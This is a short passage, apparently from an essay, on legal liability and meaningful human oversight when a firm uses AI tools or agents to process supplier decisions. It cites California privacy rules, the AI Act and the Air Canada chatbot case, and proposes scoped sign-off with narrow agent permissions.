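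Some laws already make this distinction. Under California's privacy rules, a person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the system's output, actually analyse it and have the authority to change the result. Approving a list at ten seconds per line would probably not count. The AI Act similarly requires overseers to be competent and have authority.

The manager's 950 bulk approvals don't strengthen the supplier's claim either. Air Canada had to pay even though no employee had approved its chatbot's answer, and an employer is normally liable to outsiders for its staff's mistakes. The approvals would mainly affect how the firm divides the blame internally.

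It would be better if she signed only for what she has judged: the discrepancy rule, the limits on what the agents may do, the size of the sample and the exceptions she settled. The firm would accept responsibility for the remaining errors and could set money aside for them. This would work with tools or agents. An agent with narrow permissions and a signed rule would leave responsibility clearer than a tool whose 1,000 answers somebody approved without properly checking them, provided that the firm also kept the inputs and told suppliers about mistakes as soon as it found them.
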